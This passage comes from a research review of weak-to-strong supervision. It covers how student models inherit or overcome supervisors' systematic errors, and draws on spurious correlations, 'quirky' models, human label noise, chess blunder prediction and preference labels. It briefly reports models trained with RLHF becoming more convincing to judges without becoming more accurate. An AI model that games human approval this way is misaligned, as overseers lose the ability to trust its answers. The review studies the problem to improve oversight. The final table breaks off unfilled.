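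EleutherAI reached a related conclusion after its replication found that techniques worked on some tasks and model sizes but not on others. It argued that verifying good generalization would require a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. People supervising work beyond their ability would lack such a signal, which corruption experiments have because they begin with correct labels.

### Supervisors that learn a bias from skewed data

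A supervisor can also learn systematic errors from training examples that don't represent the cases it will later judge. A model that sees cows mainly in pastures and camels mainly in deserts may learn to rely on the background and then mislabel a cow on sand. The link between animal and background is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the data but doesn't determine the right answer. The animals in unusual places are called the minority group.

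In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) distinguished the minority's share of the correctly labeled examples that train the supervisor, $\eta_\ell$, from its share of the unlabeled examples that the supervisor then labels for the student, $\eta_u$. In practice $\eta_\ell$ is often fixed, but whoever collects the student's data can influence $\eta_u$.

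Their theory covers a regression problem in which both models learn only a linear layer on top of fixed features. In the simplest case, supervisor and student represent the background in completely different ways and the student has plenty of labels. Apart from a common factor, their errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } p + M(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

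where $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data, $M$ measures how clearly the two groups differ, and $p$, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses. With $p = 2$, $M = 20$ and a test set that is half minority, the formulas give:

| $\eta_\ell$ (supervisor's data) | $\eta_u$ (student's data) | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Improvement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
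| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

When the two shares are equal, the student improves on its supervisor. The gain shrinks as the shares move apart, and it can disappear however many labels the student gets. This happens because the student can't represent how the supervisor's error varies with the background, so it learns the average of that error over its own data. The supervisor is most accurate on the mixture it trained on, and a student with a different mixture learns an error that no longer averages out.

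More generally, the theory predicts larger gains when the two models represent the group less similarly, which agrees with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gained more from supervisors unlike themselves. If the representations overlap, the best share for the student's data can differ from the supervisor's share.

The researchers tested the predictions on four image datasets. Waterbirds pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, BFFHQ links age with gender in photographs of faces, ImageNet-9 links objects with backgrounds, and their own BG-COCO links cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor scenes. The minority made up between 0 and 5% of the original training data. Supervisors and students came from five pretrained vision models, and only the final classification layer was trained.

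With a supervisor trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. With a supervisor trained on the skewed data, students gained on all four datasets when their own data were equally skewed, but gained less as the minority's share rose toward one half. Balancing the data, a standard precaution against spurious correlations, made the biased supervisor's students worse because it added more of the examples that the supervisor was likely to label wrongly.

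As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student after the usual weak-to-strong training. They kept only the examples on which the student was most confident and replaced ordinary cross-entropy with a generalized version,

$$L = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is now the probability the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives a label a probability of 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, but with $q = 0.5$ the generalized loss is 1.8, and it can never exceed 2. A label that the student finds wildly implausible therefore has less influence on it.

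Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21.1%. Selecting the confident examples contributed more than changing the loss. Removing the selection lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points, depending on the dataset and the direction of the skew.

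The method doesn't need to know which examples belong to the minority, which would be useful with human supervisors because nobody has identified all their blind spots. But when the supervisor is biased and the student's data are balanced, the selection helps partly by discarding minority examples, which brings the student's mixture closer to the supervisor's. This removes cases the supervisor gets wrong but doesn't recover the right answers to them. The selection also relies on the student being less confident about bad labels. A student that has fully learned a predictable error may repeat it with great confidence, and the selection would then keep the bad labels.

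*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes another approach to supervisors who face unfamiliar data. Several weak models label the examples, and training adjusts the weight of each supervisor along with the student's parameters. This can favor whichever supervisor performs best on the new data. It protects much less against a bias that all the supervisors share, and people often share misconceptions.

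Skewed data produce more natural errors than flipping labels by length, because the supervisor develops the bias itself from what it has and hasn't seen. People's experience is skewed too. In the theory, however, the supervisor makes errors because it has too few examples and their labels are noisy. With unlimited data it would learn the task perfectly, even if only 1% of its examples came from the minority. But people who share a false belief don't lose it by seeing more examples labeled by others who share it.

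### Plausible mistakes with a known cause

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote rules meant to resemble mistakes that someone might actually make. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question a correct label and a label from a mistaken rule. These are some of them:

| Question | Mistaken rule |
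|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of the prime meridian |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the author's first name is right |
| Does this review express a positive opinion? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply the second or contradict it? | "Contradict" or "imply" depending on whether the second has a negation word |

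The rule about negation words comes from a pattern that earlier research found in a human-made dataset. Unlike the length rules, which reverse the right answer, most of these rules replace the question with an easier or related one, as people also do.

The researchers finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed the mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. The resulting 96 "quirky" models could therefore answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in the other.

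Mallen and colleagues tested whether a model that repeats an error still represents the truth. They trained linear probes on activations from Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

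So the model's activations still contained the correct answer after it learned to output a systematic error, and probes could recover much of this information without correct labels for the hard questions. Probes worked best on the middle layers, and those on later layers sometimes followed the model's mistaken output. Methods that needed no labels did much worse when they trained on all the data, including Bob's contexts, than when they trained only on Alice's easy questions, so a reliable set of examples was valuable even for them.

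The researchers also built a detector from Alice's easy questions, and it picked out Bob's contexts with a score of up to 0.95 on the same scale. The detector still scored about 0.8 on the dataset of authors, where the models had barely learned Bob's rule, so it may have been partly detecting the name or some other difference between the contexts rather than the errors.

The models had difficulty learning the wrong labels on both the authors and capitals datasets, even though each rule takes only a few words to state. On authors, a probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.64, the same as one trained on correct labels. On capitals, the scores were 0.89 with Bob's labels and 0.93 with correct ones. (The largest city in a region is often its capital, so Bob's labels for capitals may also have been right fairly often.) A model therefore doesn't necessarily learn a rule quickly because it sounds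 natural to people, and a researcher who wants an easily imitated error has to measure how fast the student learns it.

Quirky models were trained on both the truth and the mistake, with a name in the prompt indicating which to give. A weak-to-strong student with a faulty supervisor instead gets a mixture of right and wrong labels, with nothing to mark which are which. The quirky-model results therefore show that an error and the truth can coexist inside a model, but not which of them a student would learn from mixed labels alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also looks for such hidden knowledge. It trains a second persona within the model to report what the first one doesn't disclose, rather than reading the activations from outside.

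### What a rule leaves out

A flipping rule leaves every label correct except on the inputs it targets, so a student sees correct labels on most inputs and a perfectly regular error on the rest. People's labels are less consistent. Someone who believes a myth might answer correctly when the question is worded differently, and two people with the same misconception may apply it to different cases. The SciQ mixture suggests that random noise alone won't prevent a student from learning the regular part, but noise that varies with the topic or wording could change which pattern the student learns.

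A length rule is easy to copy because it is simple, which has little to do with the original worry. A popular misconception may be very complicated to specify, yet easy to copy for a model that has read thousands of people expressing it. That ease depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so a larger or better-trained student might copy misconceptions faster while learning a length rule no faster than before. Experiments with length can therefore show what copying does to a student, but not how the danger grows as models learn more about people.

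Synthetic errors based on real misconceptions would come closer. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) developed a method for generating the wrong answers that school students give when they misunderstand something. The method produces each wrong answer with a misconception that might explain it, and checks that the two are consistent. Training on these examples made models better at simulating the answer a student with a given misconception would choose, and at inferring the misconception from the answer. The incorrect options the models generated for multiple-choice tests also became more like those written by experts.

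Such a simulator could label a weak-to-strong training set, and the researcher could set how common each misconception was while keeping the overall error rate fixed. This would combine the control of a corruption rule with errors that have some human content. But a strong student might find these errors easier to predict than real human mistakes, because the simulator is itself a language model and can only reproduce the parts of human error that a language model has learned.

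## Are human errors systematic, and can a strong model predict them?

The worry about imitation saliency depends on three assumptions: people tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes can be predicted from the question, and a model trained on human text already has most of what it needs to predict them. One of these can hold without the others. A chess player might fall for the same trap in every game while nobody else does, so the error is predictable but not shared. Thousands of people might misread the same blurred photograph in the same way, even if a language model has learned nothing about that error from text.

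### Whether people make the same mistakes

Most research on learning from wrong labels uses errors that researchers generate themselves. Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected human errors for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as truck, horse and frog. Three workers labeled each image, producing three sets of labels, each 17 or 18% wrong.

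At least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.21% of the images, and the majority label was wrong on 9.03%. These totals imply that when one worker got an image wrong, another got it wrong between 25% and 31% of the time. If errors were independent, the figure would be about 18%. Workers were therefore more likely to get some images wrong than others, but when one worker made a mistake, a second usually got the image right.

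When all three workers mislabeled an image, they agreed on the wrong answer surprisingly often. They gave a unanimous label to 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they all chose the same wrong class on about 240 images. Workers who erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would have done this on about three images. Some of the 240 images may have incorrect official labels. Workers tended to confuse similar classes, for example calling a truck an automobile or a deer a horse.

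Wei and colleagues also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About 40% of the labels were wrong, and for pine trees, shrews and streetcars the most common answer was wrong. Some labels counted as errors weren't mistakes, though. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, workers often answered "man", but the official label was "flatfish".

Laboratory experiments on vision have found more overlap. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used data from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. In the largest set, each of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on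 the same pictures. CAPA, which Goel and colleagues used to compare language models, is a variation on this measure. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for two equally accurate observers, error consistency equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. Suppose two people are each right on 75 of 100 pictures. If their error consistency is 0.33, each misses about 12 of the 25 pictures the other misses, compared with about 6 by chance. At 0.07, the overlap is about 8. The CIFAR-10N totals (the N is for noisy) imply only 0.09 to 0.16 between workers, perhaps partly because people paid three cents for ten images make more careless mistakes.

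Lapses of attention can also make people's errors overlap, even when the pictures themselves didn't cause the errors. People make more mistakes toward the end of a session, so if everyone sees the pictures in the same order, they will tend to fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each person.

The gap between people and image networks seems to be real. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed results for 52 networks and found that people were still more consistent with each other than with any network, although most differences between individual networks were too small to trust. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer networks on different pictures, reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between these networks and people.

 

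As with CAPA, a network with a low value may still be able to predict human errors, since a classifier that is always right scores 0 with everyone.

### Predicting mistakes from the input

Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' mistakes depended on the image as well as its class by sorting the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images. Mistakes differed between clusters of the same class far more than expected by chance. So within a class such as deer, the kind of picture helps predict how people will mislabel it.

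They then made synthetic labels that confused the same classes at the same rates, but at random within each class. An image network got 85.0% of test images right when trained on one worker's set of labels and 91.0% when trained on the synthetic set. Both sets had the same number of errors and confused the same classes, so the gap probably arose because the network could learn which images people get wrong. The gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and one training method designed for noisy labels almost eliminated the gap on CIFAR-10.

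*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) provides more direct evidence from the same labels. It compares the probability a network assigns to an image's label when that image is in the training data and when it is left out. For some wrong human labels, the probability was high both times, so a network that was not trained on the image still predicted the worker's wrong label. These images tended to resemble the class the worker had chosen.

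*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found something similar in text datasets, using disagreements between annotators as a source of realistic mistakes. Pretrained language models gave randomly changed labels very low probabilities, which made them easy to detect. Human mistakes were harder to separate from correct labels, and the paper attributes this to patterns in the text that models may learn. These experiments are closer to the weak-to-strong setting than the image experiments, because the models had already learned from a large body of text.

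Human errors still behave like random ones in some respects. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracks how widely a network's training gradients spread for different groups of examples. For the human labeling mistakes in CIFAR-10N, the spread rose and then collapsed, much as it did for random errors. A network may well have to memorize many of these mistakes one at a time, as exceptions.

Synthetic errors can depend on the input and still not resemble human errors. A common method generates them using randomly chosen directions in the data, which *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) says may be unsuitable for simulating experts' mistakes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) instead derives errors from degraded images, and finds that mild degradation comes closer to real human disagreement than severe degradation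 does.

### Moves and blunders in chess

Online chess offers a much larger record of human decisions, made by players of known skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the move a person played in a given position. Each network trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. The networks' peak accuracy was 51 to 53%, usually on players close to the level they had trained on.

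Ordinary chess engines, which look for the best move, matched human moves at most 46% of the time. Weakening the engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search did not make its play more human, and every version tested still matched strong players better than weak ones. A weakened chess engine therefore makes different mistakes from a weak human player, which is a reason to doubt that a small language model makes mistakes like those of a person of similar ability.

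Prediction has improved slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of moves. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses clock times and earlier moves to match 55 to 57%, depending on the players' skill. A version given only the position matched 47.6%. The position therefore leaves out some of what determines a person's move. Similarly, a student model given only a question has no information about whether the rater was tired or in a hurry, so errors with those causes appear random to it.

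These percentages cover all moves, and good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore trained other networks to predict blunders, defined as moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test positions led to a blunder, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the network predicted | Information available | Accuracy |
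|---|---|---:|
| Whether this player blunders | Board only | 67.7% |
| Whether this player blunders | Board, ratings, clock and engine evaluation | 71.7% |
| Whether more than 10% of players blunder here | Board only | 76.9% |

The last row covers positions that occurred more than ten times. The researchers suggest that groups are easier to predict because combining many decisions reduces noise. This matters for labels from many raters, since a student can copy the raters' shared mistakes without being able to predict any one person's slips. Better models of people also seem to improve most at predicting mistakes. In *Maia-2* (2024), the second version's advantage over the first was larger on errors and blunders than on the best moves.

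Players have personal quirks that a model can learn, but learning them can take a lot of data. Adapting Maia to one player improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games, as *Matilda* (2026) recounts. It did not work with about 1,000 games. A newer method needs only about 20 because it starts from what the model has learned about other players. Accuracy will still stay far below 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur does not always choose the same move in the same position.

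### What a language model already has

Maia was trained on human games, so its success is little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary pretraining. Monroe and colleagues' comparison also includes GPT-3.5, a general language model, which matched 53.7% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of being given the earlier moves, and its overall score doesn't show how well it predicted mistakes. Still, a model trained mainly on text came close to specialists trained on millions of human games.

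*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts human choices outside games. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B finetuned on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted choices with up to 64% accuracy, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, and did better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

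Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a limited understanding of instructions and relies on statistical shortcuts in its training data. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step toward a model of behavior "sans cognition". This objection matters less for imitation saliency than for psychology, because a student can copy its supervisor's errors just as well by using a shortcut as by understanding the person. However, a shortcut may stop working on a new kind of question.

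A model can also predict people's choices without behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicted the next choice well when given a real person's earlier choices, but did not behave like people when it generated the choices itself. Its simulated behavior can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on simulated Centaur participants, and some of these theories carried over to real people.

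Centaur needed training on millions of human choices, so it is hard to tell how much its pretraining contributed. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), smaller models trained on the same data predicted behaviour in familiar kinds of experiment about as well as larger ones, but larger models did better on unfamiliar kinds. Larger pretrained models may therefore start with more general knowledge of how people choose, which is consistent with the worry about imitation saliency.

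### Language models that act as people

Language models often make too few mistakes when asked to play a person. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists this "hyper accuracy" among the known problems with simulated participants, along with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. In some of the studies it reviews, models predicted the direction of an effect correctly but not its size. In *VicSim* (2025), a study of simulated victims talking to emergency dispatchers, only 4.12% of real people's utterances were free of grammatical mistakes, compared with more than 88% of language models' utterances. Even when a model was trained to produce utterances that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, over 55% had no mistakes.

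Models also tend to give answers that are too similar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites several studies in which models reproduced people's average responses but not their variety, even when the prompts described different kinds of people.

These failures are evidence against the claim that models know human errors in detail, but they don't settle it. Developers train chatbots to give correct, well-written answers, which could suppress mistakes the model is able to predict. A weak-to-strong student, by contrast, is trained to match the labels it is given. If it only has to match the most common human answer, it also doesn't need to reproduce the variety of human answers.

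### Which problems people find hard

A model that can predict people's errors should at least be able to tell which questions they find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 20 language models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question was. It then compared the estimates with difficulty levels from tests on real students. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a model put the questions in exactly the right order of difficulty, and 0 would mean its order was unrelated to the students' results.

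| Exam | Average model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| SAT math | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

More capable models were not reliably better at predicting which questions students would find hard. On SAT math, GPT-5's predictions were worse than those of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also agreed with each other more than with the students. Their own mistakes predicted difficulty even less well, because they often found it trivial to answer questions that students struggled with. Asking the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, although averaging the estimates across these roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

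This is evidence against the idea that a stronger model can automatically predict where people go wrong. But the models weren't trained on student results, and a model can have useful features that it doesn't use when answering a direct question. In the weak-to-strong experiments, probes recovered correct answers that the student models did not give. A model could also misjudge how difficult a question is for people and still predict which wrong answer they choose.

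Burns and colleagues studied question difficulty because one natural kind of systematic error is to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Most language datasets don't record how hard people find each question, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and used many such comparisons to rate each question's difficulty. They checked these ratings against human ratings where those existed, as for chess puzzles and the MATH set of mathematics problems, and against the confidence of weak models.

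The three measures agreed more on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks, where they were only weakly related. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may make them easier for a small model. Most of the language tasks had no human ratings, so the mismatch could come from errors in GPT-4's estimates. If the mismatch is real, a small model and a person with the same accuracy would get different questions wrong in those tasks, and the small model's errors would be a poor predictor of which labels people get wrong.

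### Rating work that people cannot judge

People who compare chatbot answers may favor the one that is longer, more confident or more flattering. A language model could detect all of these, since length and tone are visible in the answer and the prompt often reveals what the user would like to hear. How often such a bias produces a wrong label depends on how well the rater can judge everything else. Suppose raters choose between answers A and B according to

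$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = a\,(\text{quality of A} - \text{quality of B}) + b\,(\text{length of A} - \text{length of B})$$

where $a$ measures how well they can see quality and $b$ how much length sways them. Let A be one unit worse than B and one unit longer. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the right-hand side is −1.5 and only 18% of raters choose A. A student that learns the most common choice gets this comparison right. Now suppose the work is so difficult that $a$ falls to 0.2, while $b$ stays the same. The right-hand side becomes 0.3, and 57% choose A. The raters are no more biased than before, but their most common choice is now wrong.

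Errors on today's labeling tasks may be a poor guide to errors on later ones. Many of the CIFAR-10 workers' mistakes were slips that other workers didn't make, so a majority vote cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%. Voting can't reduce errors this way when none of the raters can tell whether a program is safe. Their errors might become more alike if they all fall back on the same cues, or more random if some guess and others rely on different cues. The shift toward approval in the timed RLHF study suggests that shared cues play some part.

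Pretraining on human text probably prepares a model to predict some of these errors better than others. Much of that text shows how people react to confidence and flattery, so a model may already be able to predict those reactions. Almost none of it is about work that nobody has yet been able to produce, so a student model would have to learn from the labels how people misjudge the substance of such work.

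## What strong models learn from real human labels

The original weak-to-strong experiments already included real human judgments, but only as the answer key. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues scored students by how often they picked the same chatbot reply as the human raters. If a rater chose the worse reply because it sounded more confident, a student that made the same choice was marked correct, so the experiment could not show whether students copied human errors.

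Suppose raters choose the better reply in 75 of 100 comparisons. A student that always chooses the better reply scores only 75% against their labels, because it disagrees with the raters' 25 mistakes. If the supervisor scores 65% and a ceiling model that has picked up some of the raters' habits scores 80%, this student has a PGR of about 0.67. A student that has learned those habits as well as the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. The low PGRs on this task therefore show that students struggled to learn human preferences from a small model's labels. A few later experiments tested more directly what happens when people supply the faulty labels, which these PGRs don't measure.

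### Guessing who wrote a blog post

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task that language models do much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five freelance annotators, all native speakers, labeled 48 training pairs for use as prompt examples and 100 test pairs. They were right on 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs. The model reached 80% with correct labels and scored lower when prompted with the annotators' labels.

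The label set is too small and too close to guessing to show that the human errors were systematic, even though this looks like a student held back by them. Five people judging 48 pairs makes 240 judgments, of which about 129 were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in seven. Even if we treat the judgments as independent, they are only about twice as likely to come from annotators who are right 54% of the time as from annotators who are guessing. Such labels would give a model little help even if the errors were unpredictable.

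A systematic error also has to recur before a model can learn it. For example, the annotators may have assumed that posts about sport came from men. If a quarter of the pairs contained that cue, the model would get 12 examples of it, some of them labeled correctly. Checking whether the model repeated the annotators' wrong answers on the 100 test pairs would help distinguish copying from confusion, but the paper compares only accuracy. The model also received the labels in a prompt rather than training on them, so there was no training loss that copying could reduce.

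The same paper has a larger test, on chatbot replies from the Alpaca dataset. After finetuning on 2,048 comparisons, each labeled by one person, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority of four people on 65.5% of test comparisons. It reached 65.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 68.0% with labels it had generated itself without human supervision. So training on these human labels did not bring out everything the model could do. However, the correct answers in this test are again decided by a vote among people, which can reveal one rater's mistakes but would count a bias that most raters share as correct.

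### Preference labels from people and from a tiny model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared human labels with those of OPT-125M, a very small model with 125 million parameters. They started with 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies and the human preference for each. They trained OPT-125M on half of the pairs and had it label the other half. Larger students then trained on that second half, using either OPT-125M's labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model scored the students' replies.

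| Student | Reward with OPT-125M's labels | Reward with human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |

The tiny model's labels came out slightly ahead for every student, but it is fair to call the two sets of labels about as good as each other. When GPT-4 compared the students' replies to 100 prompts, the two versions won about equally often. Over five other random splits of the data, the two versions of the smallest student averaged 4.81 and 4.67, a difference small enough to be chance.

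The two sets of labels led to equal results, but their errors were very different. They agreed on only 60.6% of pairs. If one reply in each pair is better, exactly one source was wrong on each of the other 39.4%, though the two may have made a similar number of errors. On the disputed pairs, the reward model scored the human choice higher 55.7% of the time and OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time. By that measure, the human labels were more accurate by 0.394 × (55.7 − 44.3), or about 4.5 percentage points. The outcome fits Li and Cai's theory, in which a supervisor's raw errors do not determine what its student inherits.

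Most of the disputes seem to have been close calls. Where the two sources agreed, the preferred reply scored 2.27 higher than the rejected one on average. Where they disagreed, OPT-125M's choice scored just 0.36 lower than the human choice. Tao and Li also trained the smallest student on several artificial label sets:

| Training labels | Agreement with people | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (no finetuning) | – | 2.2 |
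| OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels, 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| OPT-125M's labels, disputed pairs only | 0% | 4.01 |
| Flipped human labels only | 0% | 1.53 |

Every label in the last two rows contradicts the human one. The student improved a great deal when OPT-125M chose the labels, and got worse when the labels were human preferences reversed on random pairs.

In this experiment, random errors did more damage than a small model's errors at the same rate of agreement with people, even though random errors are supposed to be harmless. Random flips are as common in obvious cases as in close ones, so they sometimes teach the student to prefer a terrible reply. An error rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts mistakes in close and obvious cases equally. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* similarly reports that model-generated labels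 worked better in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors, perhaps because the generated labels fitted the model's own understanding of the task.

Tao and Li's result is weaker evidence about imitation than it might appear. OPT-125M learned from human preferences, so its labels are partly a simplified version of human ones. It probably left out many of the humans' one-off mistakes but kept any bias simple enough for a tiny model to learn, such as a preference for longer replies. If the reward model that scored the students shared such a bias, copying it would raise their scores. Both groups of students could therefore have tied while copying the same human error.

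Tao and Li also measured how closely each model's replies resembled the ones people had preferred. Across prompts, the student's similarity scores correlated more strongly with those of a student trained on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) than with those of its teacher, OPT-125M ($R^2 = 0.49$). They took this as a sign that the student had gone beyond its teacher. But OPT-125M is many times smaller and would write different replies anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how many of its labeling errors the student had copied.

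### Imitating mistakes and exploiting them

Canavan and colleagues write that training on human labels can lead models to imitate "mistakes a human would make". As evidence, they cite an experiment in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), in which Wang, Yue and Chen finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 questions and answers from educational and quiz websites, mostly in mathematics. Roughly half of the answers were wrong, and the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 37.4% to 20.2%. Finetuning instead on answers that GPT-4o had checked gave a score of 38.2%.

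The bad answers clearly hurt the model, but it's less clear that the model was imitating people. Language models had extracted and rewritten the website answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of checking in that process. They measured overall scores, so we don't know whether Qwen repeated particular mistakes. Finetuning itself may also have caused some of the damage, since even answers written by GPT-4o lowered the score slightly, to 36.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained extensively in mathematics, lost only 2.7 points when finetuned on the unchecked answers.

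Wang and colleagues made the same flawed answers useful by changing the training objective. They showed the model each question and answer and trained it to write a critique, using GPT-4o's critiques as the target, so training no longer rewarded it for reproducing a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose to 48.6%. However, the method relied on a critic that could often recognize the errors, and people supervising work beyond their ability may not have one.

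The second danger that Canavan and colleagues mention is that models become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as happened in the timed RLHF study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. This differs from copying because the model writes its own answers and earns reward when judges approve them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and judges approve all of those plus 10 of the wrong ones. If it learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 20 of them, its approval rate rises from 70% to 80% while its accuracy stays at 60%.

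The model could learn this by trial and error, even if it knew nothing at first about the mistakes people make. High imitation saliency might speed up the process, because a model that already associates a confident tone with approval has less to learn.

Human labels can also teach a strong model things that its own judgments would not. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers trained two reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons, one with production-quality human labels and one with labels Claude had generated. The human-trained one did better on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing. When the researchers used each kind of reward model to train an assistant, the assistants scored about the same overall. The human-supervised assistant scored higher on mathematics and coding but lower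 on chat and safety. Another reward model supplied those scores, so the evaluation would have missed any persuasive error that this model also failed to detect.

### When each person makes different mistakes

A model that learns from many people can outperform all of them if their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict the moves in chess games, and the network sometimes played better than any player in its data. The paper traces this to low-temperature sampling, which means almost always choosing the most probable move. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly between three bad ones, the network plays the best move nearly every time. It also repeats a mistake nearly every time if most players make it, as when 55% fall for the same trap.

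Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, make deliberate use of differences between people. Their method gives each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. It treats the annotator's label as a mixture of the student's own prediction $p$ and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label}) = \beta_i\,p(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training estimates the reliabilities while it updates the student, so an annotator whose labels keep contradicting what the student has learned from everyone else ends up with a low $\beta_i$. Suppose an annotator answers a yes-or-no question with a label that the student considers only 5% likely. Compared with naive finetuning, the pull toward that label is 47% as strong if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and about 1% as strong if it is 0.1.

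Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with real human labels. For each one they built a training pool from the annotators who agreed most and least often with the answer key. These are the accuracies of a student with 250 million parameters and one label per item:

| Dataset | Naive finetuning | REALM | Correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
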